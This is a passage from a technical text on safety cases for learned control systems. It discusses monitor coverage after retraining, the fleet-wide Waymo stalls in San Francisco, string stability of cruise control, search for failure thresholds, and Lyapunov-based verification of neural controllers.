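| Coverage of the monitor | 75% | 60% | |
| Crashes the monitor prevents | 52 | 31 | −41% |
| Crashes that remain | 17 | 20 | +18% |

C5 had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, so a larger share of its remaining errors were ones the monitor could not handle. The vehicle becomes less safe whenever the share of crashes that the monitor fails to prevent grows by a larger factor than the controller's crashes fall. Here that share rose from 25% to 40%, a factor of 1.6, while the controller's crashes fell by a factor of only 1.35.

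With the monitor on, C5 crashed more often than C2 at all four traffic levels, though the difference at the lowest level was only 4% and may be chance. An engineer who assumed the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have underestimated C5's crash rate by 39% on average. The monitored vehicle still crashed less often with C5 than with C1, so training reduced crashes over the whole period.

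The cars were far worse than any real product, with a controller crash every one to three kilometres. The monitor also could not cause accidents in this setup, whereas sudden braking in real traffic can cause a rear-end collision. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, but do not address how common it is.

### Sorting changes by their effect on the safety case

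Not every change calls for new evidence. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) classifies changes that a system makes to itself during operation. One part of such a system does the job, and another monitors it and adjusts its settings. The paper's example is a water heater, which becomes dangerous if its outflow stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds.

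| Type | What engineers know before deployment | Water heater example | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The change cannot affect safety functions | A separate monitor cuts the power if the water is too hot | The change does not interfere with the monitor |
| I | Every possible setting is safe throughout the ODD | Ten tested controller settings | The system uses only these settings and switches between them safely |
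| II | Every setting is safe under certain conditions | A fast-heating setting for rapid inflow below 2 °C | The conditions hold now, and the system can cope if they stop holding |
| III | Nobody can list the possible settings | A neural network that the heater retrains | The heater checks each new network adequately and monitors its own safety in operation |

The safety case stays the same for Types 0 and I. For Types II and III, the system updates part of its own case as it operates. In the Type II example, the heater has to record that the new setting is safe only with cold, fast inflow. If the inflow later warms up, this condition fails even though the heater has not changed. In the Type III example, one safety performance indicator is the time the outflow spends within 5% of the 90 °C limit. If this exceeds 60 seconds in an hour, the heater resets its controller.

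Whether a system learns does not determine the type of change it makes. A learned program that chooses among ten settings, each safe everywhere, makes Type I changes, because a bad choice wastes energy but endangers no one. Switching between settings still needs evidence of safety, because an abrupt change between two steering settings can jolt the shuttle into its weave even when each setting is stable.

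Diemert and Weber have tried the scheme only on the water heater and acknowledge that it may be incomplete. Type 0 is the easiest to misapply. The heater's monitor measures the dangerous temperature directly and can cut the power regardless of what the controller does. The monitor in the driving simulation could prevent only some crashes, and the number depended on the controller. Retraining a driving network behind an unchanged monitor is therefore not a Type 0 change, even if the network and monitor share no hardware or software.

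### Which evidence to regenerate

A developer's update from the workshop falls outside this classification, because the system does not change itself. It resembles Type III, since nobody could list the new weights when they wrote the original case, but the developer has time to test them before release. Evidence survives the update if it does not depend on the updated part or on the kinds of errors that part makes. For a shuttle with a retrained steering controller, this gives:

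| Evidence for the old version | After the update |
|---|---|
| Proof that the braking code reacts in time | Keep, if the code and its processor load are unchanged |
| Results of driving tests | Repeat all of them, including those unrelated to the update |
| Steering delay at which weaving starts | Search for it again, from smooth and rough starts |
| Coverage of the safety monitor | Measure again with the new controller |
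| Failure-free hours of the whole shuttle | Start a new count, or justify a discount for the old hours |

If the operator replaces only the pedestrian detector, the weaving threshold remains valid as long as the steering controller does not use the detector's output. Engineers still have to remeasure the monitor's coverage.

Developers who retrain regularly may want to argue that their training procedure is safe, so that they can test each new version less. To support that claim, they need results from many runs of the procedure, including failed ones. Ding's runs show that one successful run is not enough near a threshold. The labels for these tests must come from outside the model.

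Remeasuring the monitor's coverage becomes harder as the controller improves, because the measurement needs controller errors. Estimating a coverage of 60% to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 errors. The simulated C5 would make that many in about 200 km of dense traffic, but a controller that makes one dangerous error every 10,000 km would have to drive a million kilometres. Developers can reduce the distance by simulating difficult situations more often than they occur on the road, but they then have to show that the simulated errors are the kinds the new controller makes in service.

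## When each vehicle is safe and the fleet is not

Engineers can repeat every test of a shuttle after an update and still miss a threshold that exists only when many vehicles are on the road. Vehicles share streets, mobile networks, charging stations and the people who help them remotely. When many vehicles need the same resource at once, each can behave as its safety case describes while together they block traffic in a city. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

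### The blackout

That afternoon a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to roughly 130,000 customers, according to T&D World's *PG&E Continues Restoration Efforts Following Substation Fire Impacting 130,000 Customers* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its cars in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services.

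Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also sends a request to a human remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Remote assistants do not drive the cars, and the software can reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). As of February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, but the number on duty during the blackout may have been different.

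The city's transport agency replied to Waymo on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings give most of this timeline:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo's cars meet the first dark traffic lights | Waymo |
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins, and peaks about two hours later | T&D World |
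| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall | Waymo |
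| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of stopped cars | SFMTA |

Waymo's cars mostly coped with the dark traffic lights for about five hours. Problems began around 5 pm, two hours after the outage peaked, and Waymo stopped its service within an hour. Reports of stopped cars were most frequent after the service stopped.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's managers said they had not stopped sooner because they wanted passengers to finish their trips and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The company's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo himself about blocked streets five times in three hours,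 according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

An earlier sign of this weakness came on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same line during another emergency, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response. That problem also ended only after the mayor sent a text.

### What the figures count

| Figure | What it counts |
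|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that were in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 pm |
| 1,593 | Stops in that area of two minutes or more in which a car could not go on without help |
| More than 7,000 | Dark traffic lights that the cars crossed that day |
| 62 to 64 | Cars that people had to move by hand |

News reports often confused the number of stops with the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary of the hearing by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, both mention more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. The 829 cars in the area stopped about twice each on average. Waymo says some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as a car waiting behind another stationary vehicle. Even if every stop had happened at a dark traffic light, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

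The number of cars moved by hand is uncertain by one or two. Waymo told the commission that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63. A spokesman told KQED that Waymo's staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that emergency workers moved a car in two cases. SFCTA counts at least 63 in all. The city's records show that emergency workers moved cars in at least four incidents. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes the 63 as cars stopped in intersections, but Waymo's count of retrievals includes cars parked out of the way.

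The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, cars blocked buses or trams, delaying one by 41 minutes. The SFMTA considers this a serious undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also acknowledges that the effects of the stopped cars can be hard to separate from those of the blackout.

### Rival explanations

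In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, Waymo blamed a backlog of requests after the blackout caused a "concentrated spike". The company had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution when its service was small, and the check had worked in smaller outages. This explanation fits the late start and the later recovery of nearly all the stopped cars, which drove on. But it rests on Waymo's own account, and the company has not published how many requests came in or how long they waited.

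CBS News reported instead that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. That would also have left cars waiting for an answer. The late start does not rule this out, because mobile masts often have batteries that last a few hours after a power cut. In its filing, Waymo mentions slow responses but not a loss of connection. The cars' connection logs could show which explanation is right, but they are not public.

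Poor triage could have made a backlog worse. Soon after the blackout, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies lack good systems for sorting requests when too many arrive. If ten robotaxis are standing in a line, an assistant who answers the tenth car first achieves nothing. Smith called this speculation, but Waymo later told the city that it had created a system for prioritising problems, so its earlier triage probably had room for improvement. Smith also raised the possibility that the cars received advice and rejected it, but there is no public evidence for that.

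Regulation explains little about the backlog, because Waymo chose to make its cars wait for confirmation and changed that behaviour with a software update, without any change in the rules. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed regulation, telling CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection but that the rules required one.

The backlog is the best supported of these explanations, and poor triage may have added to it.

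### The queue

Nobody outside the companies knows how often driverless cars request help. Seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose the rate to US Senator Edward J. Markey, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The rates in this example are therefore assumptions.

Suppose 70 assistants each deal with one request a minute, so that together they can handle 70 a minute. If requests come at random and some take longer than others, standard queueing theory gives these average waits:

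| Requests per minute | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 60 | Under 1 second |
| 68 | About 20 seconds |
| 69 | About 50 seconds |
| 90 | Over 8 minutes after half an hour, and rising |

The staff can handle 70 requests a minute. Below that rate the queue keeps emptying, and above it the queue grows until the surge ends. At 90 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request has to wait 600/70, or about 8.6 minutes. If requests then fall back to 60 a minute, the staff clear only 10 more a minute than come in, and the queue takes another hour to empty.

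When cars request help independently, surges like this are very unlikely. If requests averaged 60 a minute, the count would usually vary by about 8 either way, and 70 assistants could cope. In a blackout, hundreds of cars meet dark traffic lights at the same time. A company that plans its staffing from ordinary days is assuming that requests are independent, much as an engineer who multiplies two sensors' miss rates is assuming that their misses are independent.

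The example overstates the queue's growth in one way, since a waiting car doesn't send new requests. If all 90 requests a minute came from the 829 cars in the blackout area, and waiting cars caused no further trouble, the queue would level off at about 115 cars, with a wait of less than two minutes. Waits would be longer only if answers were slower, there were fewer staff, or a feedback loop created more requests.

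Stopped cars create such feedback because they block other cars, which then request help too. Smith noted that some robotaxis blocked others during the blackout. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, said in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) that if the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights".

To see the effect, let *B* be the number of waiting cars, *λ* the ordinary requests per minute, *c* the number the staff can handle, and *q* the extra requests per minute that each waiting car causes, less those it would have sent while driving. While there is a queue,

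d*B*/d*t* = *λ* − *c* + *qB*.

With *λ* = 60, *c* = 70 and *q* = 0.05 (one extra request every 20 minutes), the right side is zero at *B* = 200. This is a hilltop like the one in the equation with *r*. A shorter queue shrinks and a longer one grows, even though ordinary demand is the same.

If a surge raises *λ* to 90, 114 cars are waiting after five minutes. If the surge ends then, the queue empties in about 17 minutes. If it lasts ten minutes, 259 cars are waiting, and the queue keeps growing even after demand returns to 60. To shrink it, the company then needs more than 73 assistants, or more than 85 if it waits until 500 cars are stuck. The queue stops growing only when most of the cars in the area are standing still or people start removing them.

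This would explain why the trouble appeared suddenly after hours of calm and why it continued after Waymo had suspended its service. A simpler explanation for why it continued is that the recalled cars still had to drive past dark traffic lights on their way to the depot. Nobody has published a measurement of *q*, so it is unclear whether the fleet passed a tipping point or just had too many requests.

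Testing a single car could not have revealed the problem under either explanation. A car alone in a dark district gets its answer within seconds, and so do ten cars. The cars have learned components, but the transition came from a waiting rule and a limited staff. The safety argument for each car depends on a claim about response time that holds only up to a certain number of simultaneous requests. For the same reason, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, another specialist in autonomous systems, want additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, as Cyprus Mail reported.

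Waymo now has an internal alert that notifies staff when requests about dark lights rise suddenly, so they have a chance to act while the queue is short. The company can also reduce the number of requests by marking a region as blacked out, so that cars there no longer need to contact an assistant at dark lights, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

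Skipping the check lowers *λ* but also removes a protection, so the safety case needs evidence that cars cross dark intersections safely without the check. The 7,000 crossings, which Waymo says passed without incident, provide some. By the rule of three, they would put the failure rate below about 1 in 2,300 crossings, but only if they were independent and made without help. Waymo has not said how many followed a confirmation.

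### The fireworks gridlock of July 2026

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to the north of San Francisco for a fireworks show. Robotaxis again stood still in the streets, this time without a blackout. More than 30 became stuck in the only parking area for the show, and some ran out of charge in the traffic and had to be towed, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Waymo declined to give totals.

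At one junction, a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled Waymo car instead of driving round it, and traffic backed up far into the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) quotes a resident who watched human drivers slowly realise that they had to overtake the robotaxis one by one.

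This time the shared resource was road space. Traffic jams drained the cars' batteries, and cars without charge made the jams worse. Tow trucks got caught in the same traffic, so some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes Lurie's letter to the state, which said that manual overrides, which let emergency workers take control of a car, reportedly "did not work as designed". A safety case that counts on tow trucks to clear stopped cars relies on a protection that tends to fail in the conditions that stop the cars.

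It is unclear how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. Uber, which competes with Waymo, told the city that 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less at 9 pm, and blamed Waymo cars for blocking key roads. That figure does not measure Waymo's share of the congestion. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, calling the stalled cars only one part of a "stew of bad things". The city's transport managers said that the network could not handle so many visitors, and passengers reported buses that barely moved.

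Waymo's changes after the blackout could do little here because they concerned dark traffic lights. Fixing the cause of one fleet failure does not necessarily prevent the next, because the cars still stop in the road when they cannot go on and still block one another.

The fireworks were announced in advance, however, so the city and the company could have kept the cars away. For the Fleet Week festival that October, robotaxis were not allowed into the northern waterfront between 10 am and 6 pm, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. This amounts to removing a regime from the ODD, which works for a scheduled festival but not for an unexpected blackout.

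### Chains of cars that keep their distance

Cars can also destabilise one another without sharing any staff or service. This can happen with adaptive cruise control, which measures the distance to the car in front and adjusts speed to keep a safe gap. These controllers are usually hand-designed, but a learned controller that follows another car can have the same problem.

A simple version sets the acceleration to

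*k*₁ × (gap − *hv*) + *k*₂ × (*u* − *v*),

where *v* is the car's own speed, *u* is the speed of the car in front and *h* is the desired time gap in seconds. The numbers *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the car reacts to a wrong distance and to a difference in speed. With positive values, one car behind a steady leader always settles at the right distance.

In a chain of cars, it also matters whether each one passes on a larger change in speed than it receives. If none does, engineers call the chain string stable. For this controller, the condition is

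*k*₁*h*² + 2*k*₂*h* ≥ 2.

Take *k*₁ = 0.1, *k*₂ = 0.3 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The left side is 1.1, so the chain is unstable. When the leader's speed rises and falls about every 32 seconds, each car's speed varies about 8% more than that of the car in front. Suppose the traffic is moving at 50 km/h and the leader's speed varies by 5 km/h either way. The tenth follower's speed then varies by about 11 km/h, the twentieth's by 23 and the thirtieth's by 48, so the thirtieth car almost stops in each cycle.

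In a test with two cars, the follower would settle smoothly and swing only 8% more than its leader, a difference that is easy to mistake for measurement error. Lengthening the time gap to about 2.4 seconds would make the chain stable, but fewer cars would fit on the road.

Road measurements have shown this instability in production cars. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2021), in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, studied seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They drove more than 1,200 miles with one car following another under adaptive cruise control, and fitted an equation of this kind to each model's behaviour. All seven were string unstable. This result depends on how well the fitted equations describe the cars, and it applies to the kinds of speed changes the researchers tested.

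The result shows that a manufacturer cannot infer how thirty cars will behave from a test of two. It does not show that automated cars make traffic worse than people do, because human drivers also amplify speed changes. That is why a motorway can come to a standstill with no accident or roadworks ahead.

Waymo could see its whole fleet and recall it, but no operator is responsible for a chain of cars on a motorway. Those cars may come from ten manufacturers, each with a safety case for its own model.

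## Finding and bounding thresholds before deployment

Engineers can look for a threshold by running the system under harder and harder conditions, in a simulator or on a track, until it fails. This finds concrete failures but doesn't show that there are no others. Engineers can also write a mathematical model of the system and prove that the model recovers from every state within some range. That proof may not hold for the real system if the model is inaccurate.

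### Narrowing in on one threshold

Suppose the shuttle holds its lane at a steering delay of 0.10 seconds and weaves at 0.50. Testing every hundredth of a second in between takes 39 tests. Bisection, which always tests the middle of the remaining interval, finds the threshold to within a hundredth of a second in six.

Bisection assumes that the system passes everywhere on one side of a single threshold and fails everywhere on the other, and that a repeated test gives the same result. Learned drivers often violate both assumptions. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, varied one measured condition at a time for seven driving programs in the CARLA simulator, six of them learned. In one scene, two parked cars left a gap that shrank in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The car was 1.84 metres wide. The researchers ran each program three times per width and estimated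 two thresholds, the width at which it attempts the gap half the time and the width at which it gets through without contact half the time. These are the results for six of the seven:

| Driver | Attempts the gap from | Passes cleanly from |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m |
| BridgeDrive | Every width | 2.90 m |
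| SimLingo | Every width | 3.38 m |

The dangerous gap widths lie between the threshold at which a driver goes ahead and the threshold at which it can get through without hitting anything. That range is 2 centimetres for TFv6 and 32 centimetres for HiP-AD. BridgeDrive and SimLingo drove on even when the parked cars closed the road completely. A safety case needs both thresholds, because a driver that stops at a gap it cannot get through is slow but not dangerous.

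The figures are rough because two runs with identical settings could end differently. With three runs per width, the 95% interval for TFv6's first threshold is 2.59 to 3.06 metres. Running all seven drivers already took about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

Some drivers had no single threshold. With a vending machine and two bins at the roadside, TFv6 did not drive past in 20 of 36 runs. This happened even when nothing stuck out into the lane, and TFv6 passed every time only when the machine stuck out furthest. Bisecting between these two conditions would have suggested that larger obstacles are safer.

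Thresholds also differed between scenes. SimLingo needed the widest gap between parked cars, but it got through a narrower corridor than any other driver, down to 2.44 metres, when the obstacles were a vending machine and street barriers. A threshold measured with one kind of obstacle is therefore weak evidence of the threshold with another.

Bulat and colleagues also tested a warehouse robot before and after further training. When stacked cartons left no way through, the original robot stopped in all 15 runs, while the retrained robot drove into the cartons in all 15. The retrained robot did pass every gap that was wide enough, so a tester who counted only clean passes would have reported an improvement.

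### Conditions that interact

Testing one condition at a time works only if each condition's effect does not depend on the others. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, examined a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a car reversing at speed spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. The controller's reported success rate was 90.11% on dry asphalt from a single starting condition. They varied six things: the weather, the pause before the manoeuvre, the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer, the heading at which it steers back, the lighting, and how long the simulation continued afterwards. The controller passed in 195 of the 1,152 combinations, or 16.9%.

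That drop overstates the controller's weakness on the road, because the test deliberately changed two of the controller's own settings, the reverse speed and the heading. But even the best pair of settings passed in only 56.2% of cases. The two settings also interacted. Steering back later helped at a reverse speed of 10 metres per second, but at 6 metres per second only the earliest of the three headings worked at all.

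The least obvious condition was the pause before the manoeuvre, which few engineers would think to list in an operational design domain. When the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, every attempt failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension.

Varying one factor at a time from a fixed starting point would take 15 tests here, but would find the interaction only with a lucky starting point. Testing all 1,152 combinations is feasible in a simulator but not with a real car. A compromise is to choose tests so that every pair of values from different factors occurs together at least once, which takes at least 16 tests. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) builds test sets of this general kind, called covering arrays, and adds tests at the edges of each range. A pairwise set can still miss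 a failure that needs three particular values at once.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues instead let earlier results decide where to test next. Their search ran in four stages:

- 128 trials at the corners, meaning every combination of lowest and highest values in each kind of weather
- 60 trials that bisected between conditions with different outcomes
- 32 trials in the middle of the ranges
- 411 trials on the neighbours of every condition that had passed, until failures or the edge of the grid enclosed each safe zone

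In these 631 trials, 55% of the total, the search found 181 of the 195 conditions in which the controller works. The other 14 lay in two sparse pockets. Missing them does little harm, since the operator only rules out conditions that would have been fine.

The method would save fewer tests on a controller that usually works, because it tests all neighbours of each success and so would have to test almost the whole grid. It also cannot detect changes between the grid's values, which for reverse speed were 6, 10, 14 and 18 metres per second.

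A search can also yield a formula for the boundary. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) spread 20,000 simulated trials of two pre-programmed robot arms evenly over the possible conditions, then ran 10,000 more with one of the arms in the zone where it succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. The trials took under 14 hours on one computer. The resulting formula predicts that the arm fails half the time at a friction coefficient of 0.56 with a half-kilogram object and 0.82 with a one-kilogram object. A single friction limit would therefore be too strict for light objects or too lax for heavy ones. The formula is approximate, as the model behind it gives a failed trial a higher risk than a successful one only 78% of the time.

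### Sweeping back down, and faster

A bisection that resets the shuttle before each test finds only the delay at which the weave starts, 0.30 seconds. To find where the weave stops, an engineer has to raise the delay in small steps without resetting until the shuttle weaves, then lower it until the shuttle drives straight again, at 0.20 seconds. The safety case should use 0.20 seconds as its limit, because a pothole can start the weave at any delay between 0.20 and 0.30 seconds.

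Each step has to last long enough for the shuttle to settle. According to the loop equation, at a delay of 0.29 seconds a swing takes about 12 seconds to shrink to a tenth of its size, and it takes longer closer to the threshold. If the engineer changes the delay too quickly, the weave has no time to grow noticeable on the way up or to die out on the way down, so the engineer records too high a threshold going up and too low a threshold coming down.

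Some systems, like the heated tube at 2.16 volts, tip only when conditions change quickly, so a slow sweep will not reveal the problem. Engineers have to vary the size and speed of a change together. For the shuttle, they could move the lane sideways by 20 centimetres, 50 centimetres and 1 metre, each over a quarter of a second, one second and four seconds. If the earlier limit of 1.5 metres per second is right, the shuttle will follow a one-metre shift over one second but lose the lane if the shift takes a quarter of a second. It will follow the 20-centimetre shift at any speed, because its cameras lose the markings only at 30 centimetres.

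### How many random tests it takes

If failures fill a share *p* of the test space, *n* random tests all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1%, this falls below 5% at *n* = 299. An engineer therefore needs 299 random tests for a 95% chance of hitting the failure region at least once. The number rises quickly if the failure needs several conditions at once. Suppose each of them has to lie in one particular tenth of its range:

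| Conditions involved | Share of the space that fails | Random tests for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 6 | 0.0001% | About 3 million |

This assumes that the system always fails inside the region. If it fails there only half the time, the first figure rises to 598.

If 299 tests all pass, the rule of three lets us claim with 95% confidence that failures fill less than 1% of the test space. We still do not know where any failures are, and a region that fills 1% of the test space may account for far more than 1% of real journeys.

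Adaptive searches find failures with fewer tests. *Where World Models Break* (2026) compares search methods on a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Each search could pick 64 tests from 12,016. The best adaptive method reached a preset level of failure 54.7% of the time, compared with 10.9% for random search.

Random tests can also land too far beyond the threshold. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for scenes in which a simulated robot sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. They varied 25 features of its surroundings, such as the positions of objects, the camera and the light. Sampling evenly across the full ranges, with 3,200 runs for each of three learned controllers, found 0, 29 and 179 such scenes, because most scenes were so strange that the robot always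 failed. An adaptive search found hundreds for each controller.

An adaptive search that finds no failures is harder to convert into a bound on the failure rate, because its tests are not a random sample and the 299-test calculation does not apply. A safety case can use adaptive tests to find failures and a separate set of random tests to bound the rate of those that remain.

### What a search adds to the safety case

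ISO 21448, a standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise without any component failing, sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. A search that finds an unsafe situation moves it from "unknown and unsafe" to "known and unsafe", where engineers can fix the system or take the situation out of the ODD.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a framework that used language models to invent and criticise obstacle layouts for a simulated robot that had learned to visit numbered tiles in order. The robot failed more often in these layouts than in random ones. For each of 512 layouts, the framework stored the exact positions, a description in words and the results of 50 runs. In one of the worst, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, the robot hit obstacles 89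 times in 50 runs. Because the positions are stored, an assessor can rerun that layout after every software update.

All these boundaries were found in simulators. Kim fine-tuned a learned robot controller on a public set of tasks, and it succeeded 97.65% of the time in those tasks' simulator. It completed none of the 68 industrial tasks in a different simulator. Chandra Shekar and colleagues drove a real car through the J-turn twice. It turned by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the simulated average of 181.6, but the simulated sideways forces were 3.5 and 11 times as large as the real ones, and some exceeded what any tyre can produce. A threshold that depends on angles might carry over from that simulator to the road, but one that depends on forces would not.

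### A quantity that must keep falling

Proofs of recovery usually rely on a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number *V* to every state of the system. *V* is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must keep falling until the system reaches the target. An example is the height of a marble above the bottom of a bowl as it creeps down through honey.

The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the system returns to its target. If *V* falls everywhere inside one of its closed contours, the system cannot cross that contour from the inside, because *V* would have to rise. Every state inside the contour is therefore in the region of attraction.

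Engineers can usually prove recovery only from a smaller set of states than the system really recovers from. In the equation with two valleys, at *r* = 0, the height above the valley floor is a Lyapunov function for the normal state at *x* = 1. The largest contour below the hilltop encloses the states between 0 and 1.41, so recovery is guaranteed from those states, but the system returns to 1 from every positive state. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports that a neural network that holds an iron ball at a fixed height also appears to recover from more states than the proof covers.

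A safety case can use such a region directly. If the states that a pothole of a given size can push the shuttle into are known, and all of them lie inside the proven region, no pothole of that size can tip it.

### Verified neural controllers

For a neural controller, nobody can write down *V* by inspection, so researchers train a second network as *V* alongside the controller. They must then show that *V* falls at every state, including the infinitely many that training never sampled. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, divide the states into rectangular cells. In each cell, a solver computes an upper limit on how much *V* can change in one time step of 0.05 seconds. If the limit is negative in every cell, *V* falls throughout the area the cells cover. They then enlarge that area ring by ring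 until the check fails.

One test was balancing a pendulum, whose state consists of its angle and speed. With the best design, recovery was proved over an average area of 821 (radians times radians per second) in about four minutes, including training. The task was easy because the motor was about eight times as strong as it needed to be to hold the pendulum against gravity. For a vehicle following a circle at 2 metres per second, the same design covered an average area of 24 (metres times radians). A simple quadratic formula for *V* covered 56, so using the network was not always worthwhile. The proofs leave out a small zone around the target, where *V* changes too little for the solver to decide.

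*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) shows how the effort grows with the number of state variables. The sizes in this table are in each system's own units, so only those for the two pendulums can be compared.

| System | State variables | What they established | Size of region | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | Recovery | 2,947 | 4 seconds |
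| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | Recovery | 1,169 | 4 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | Recovery | 122 | 4 seconds |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Recovery | 306 | 21 hours |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | The drone never leaves one particular set of states | Not reported | 58 hours |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof, but over a million simulated flights recovered | – | – |

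The weaker motor cut the pendulum's region by 60%. A motor that weakens with age would also shrink the region, but the proof in the safety case would still describe the new motor.

Computing time depends heavily on the method. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that it takes one to two hours on a CPU, or five to eight minutes on a GPU, to show that *V* falls for a drone in a vertical plane. According to *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), exact proofs of this kind have reached systems with six to twelve state variables.

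Some of the larger results prove less than they seem to. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes a controller for a drone with ten state variables, with a proof that nearby flight paths converge throughout a region. In 100 simulated flights that started inside the region, some left it. They returned, but the proof does not apply outside the region and so did not guarantee this. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), one benchmark replaces the drone's physics with a small neural network that approximates them, so a proof applies only to the approximation.

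These controllers are tiny (the pendulum's has 177 adjustable numbers) and receive the state directly. The shuttle's camera network takes millions of input values, far too many for this kind of proof. Engineers could still prove recovery for a small steering controller that receives the shuttle's position in the lane as a number. They would then have to test the cameras to support the premise that this number is accurate.

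### Switching between controllers

Proving that each controller is stable does not prove that a system that switches between them is. Suppose the shuttle has a gentle steering controller for open streets and a firm one for narrow lanes. Both act like a spring that pulls the shuttle to the centre:

sideways acceleration = −*k* × offset − 0.2 × sideways speed,

with *k* = 1 for the gentle controller and *k* = 9 for the firm one. With either controller alone, a 10-centimetre swing shrinks to about 5.5 centimetres in six seconds.

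Suppose the software uses the firm controller whenever the shuttle moves towards the centre and the gentle one whenever it moves away. The firm spring throws the shuttle back at high speed, and the gentle spring is too weak to stop it quickly on the other side. Each crossing makes the swing about two and a half times as wide, so after six seconds the original 10 centimetres have grown to about 1.5 metres. A learned program that chooses between the controllers could arrive at this rule, although nobody would write it on purpose, and a flickering sensor could trigger the same sequence.

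Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, which falls only while that controller is active. At a switch, the engineer has to change from one function to the other, and the new one may have a higher value for the same state. Let *u* be the largest factor by which the value can jump, and let *a* be the rate at which it decays between switches. If *t* is the time between two switches, the value changes by a factor of at most

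*u* × *e*^(−*at*).

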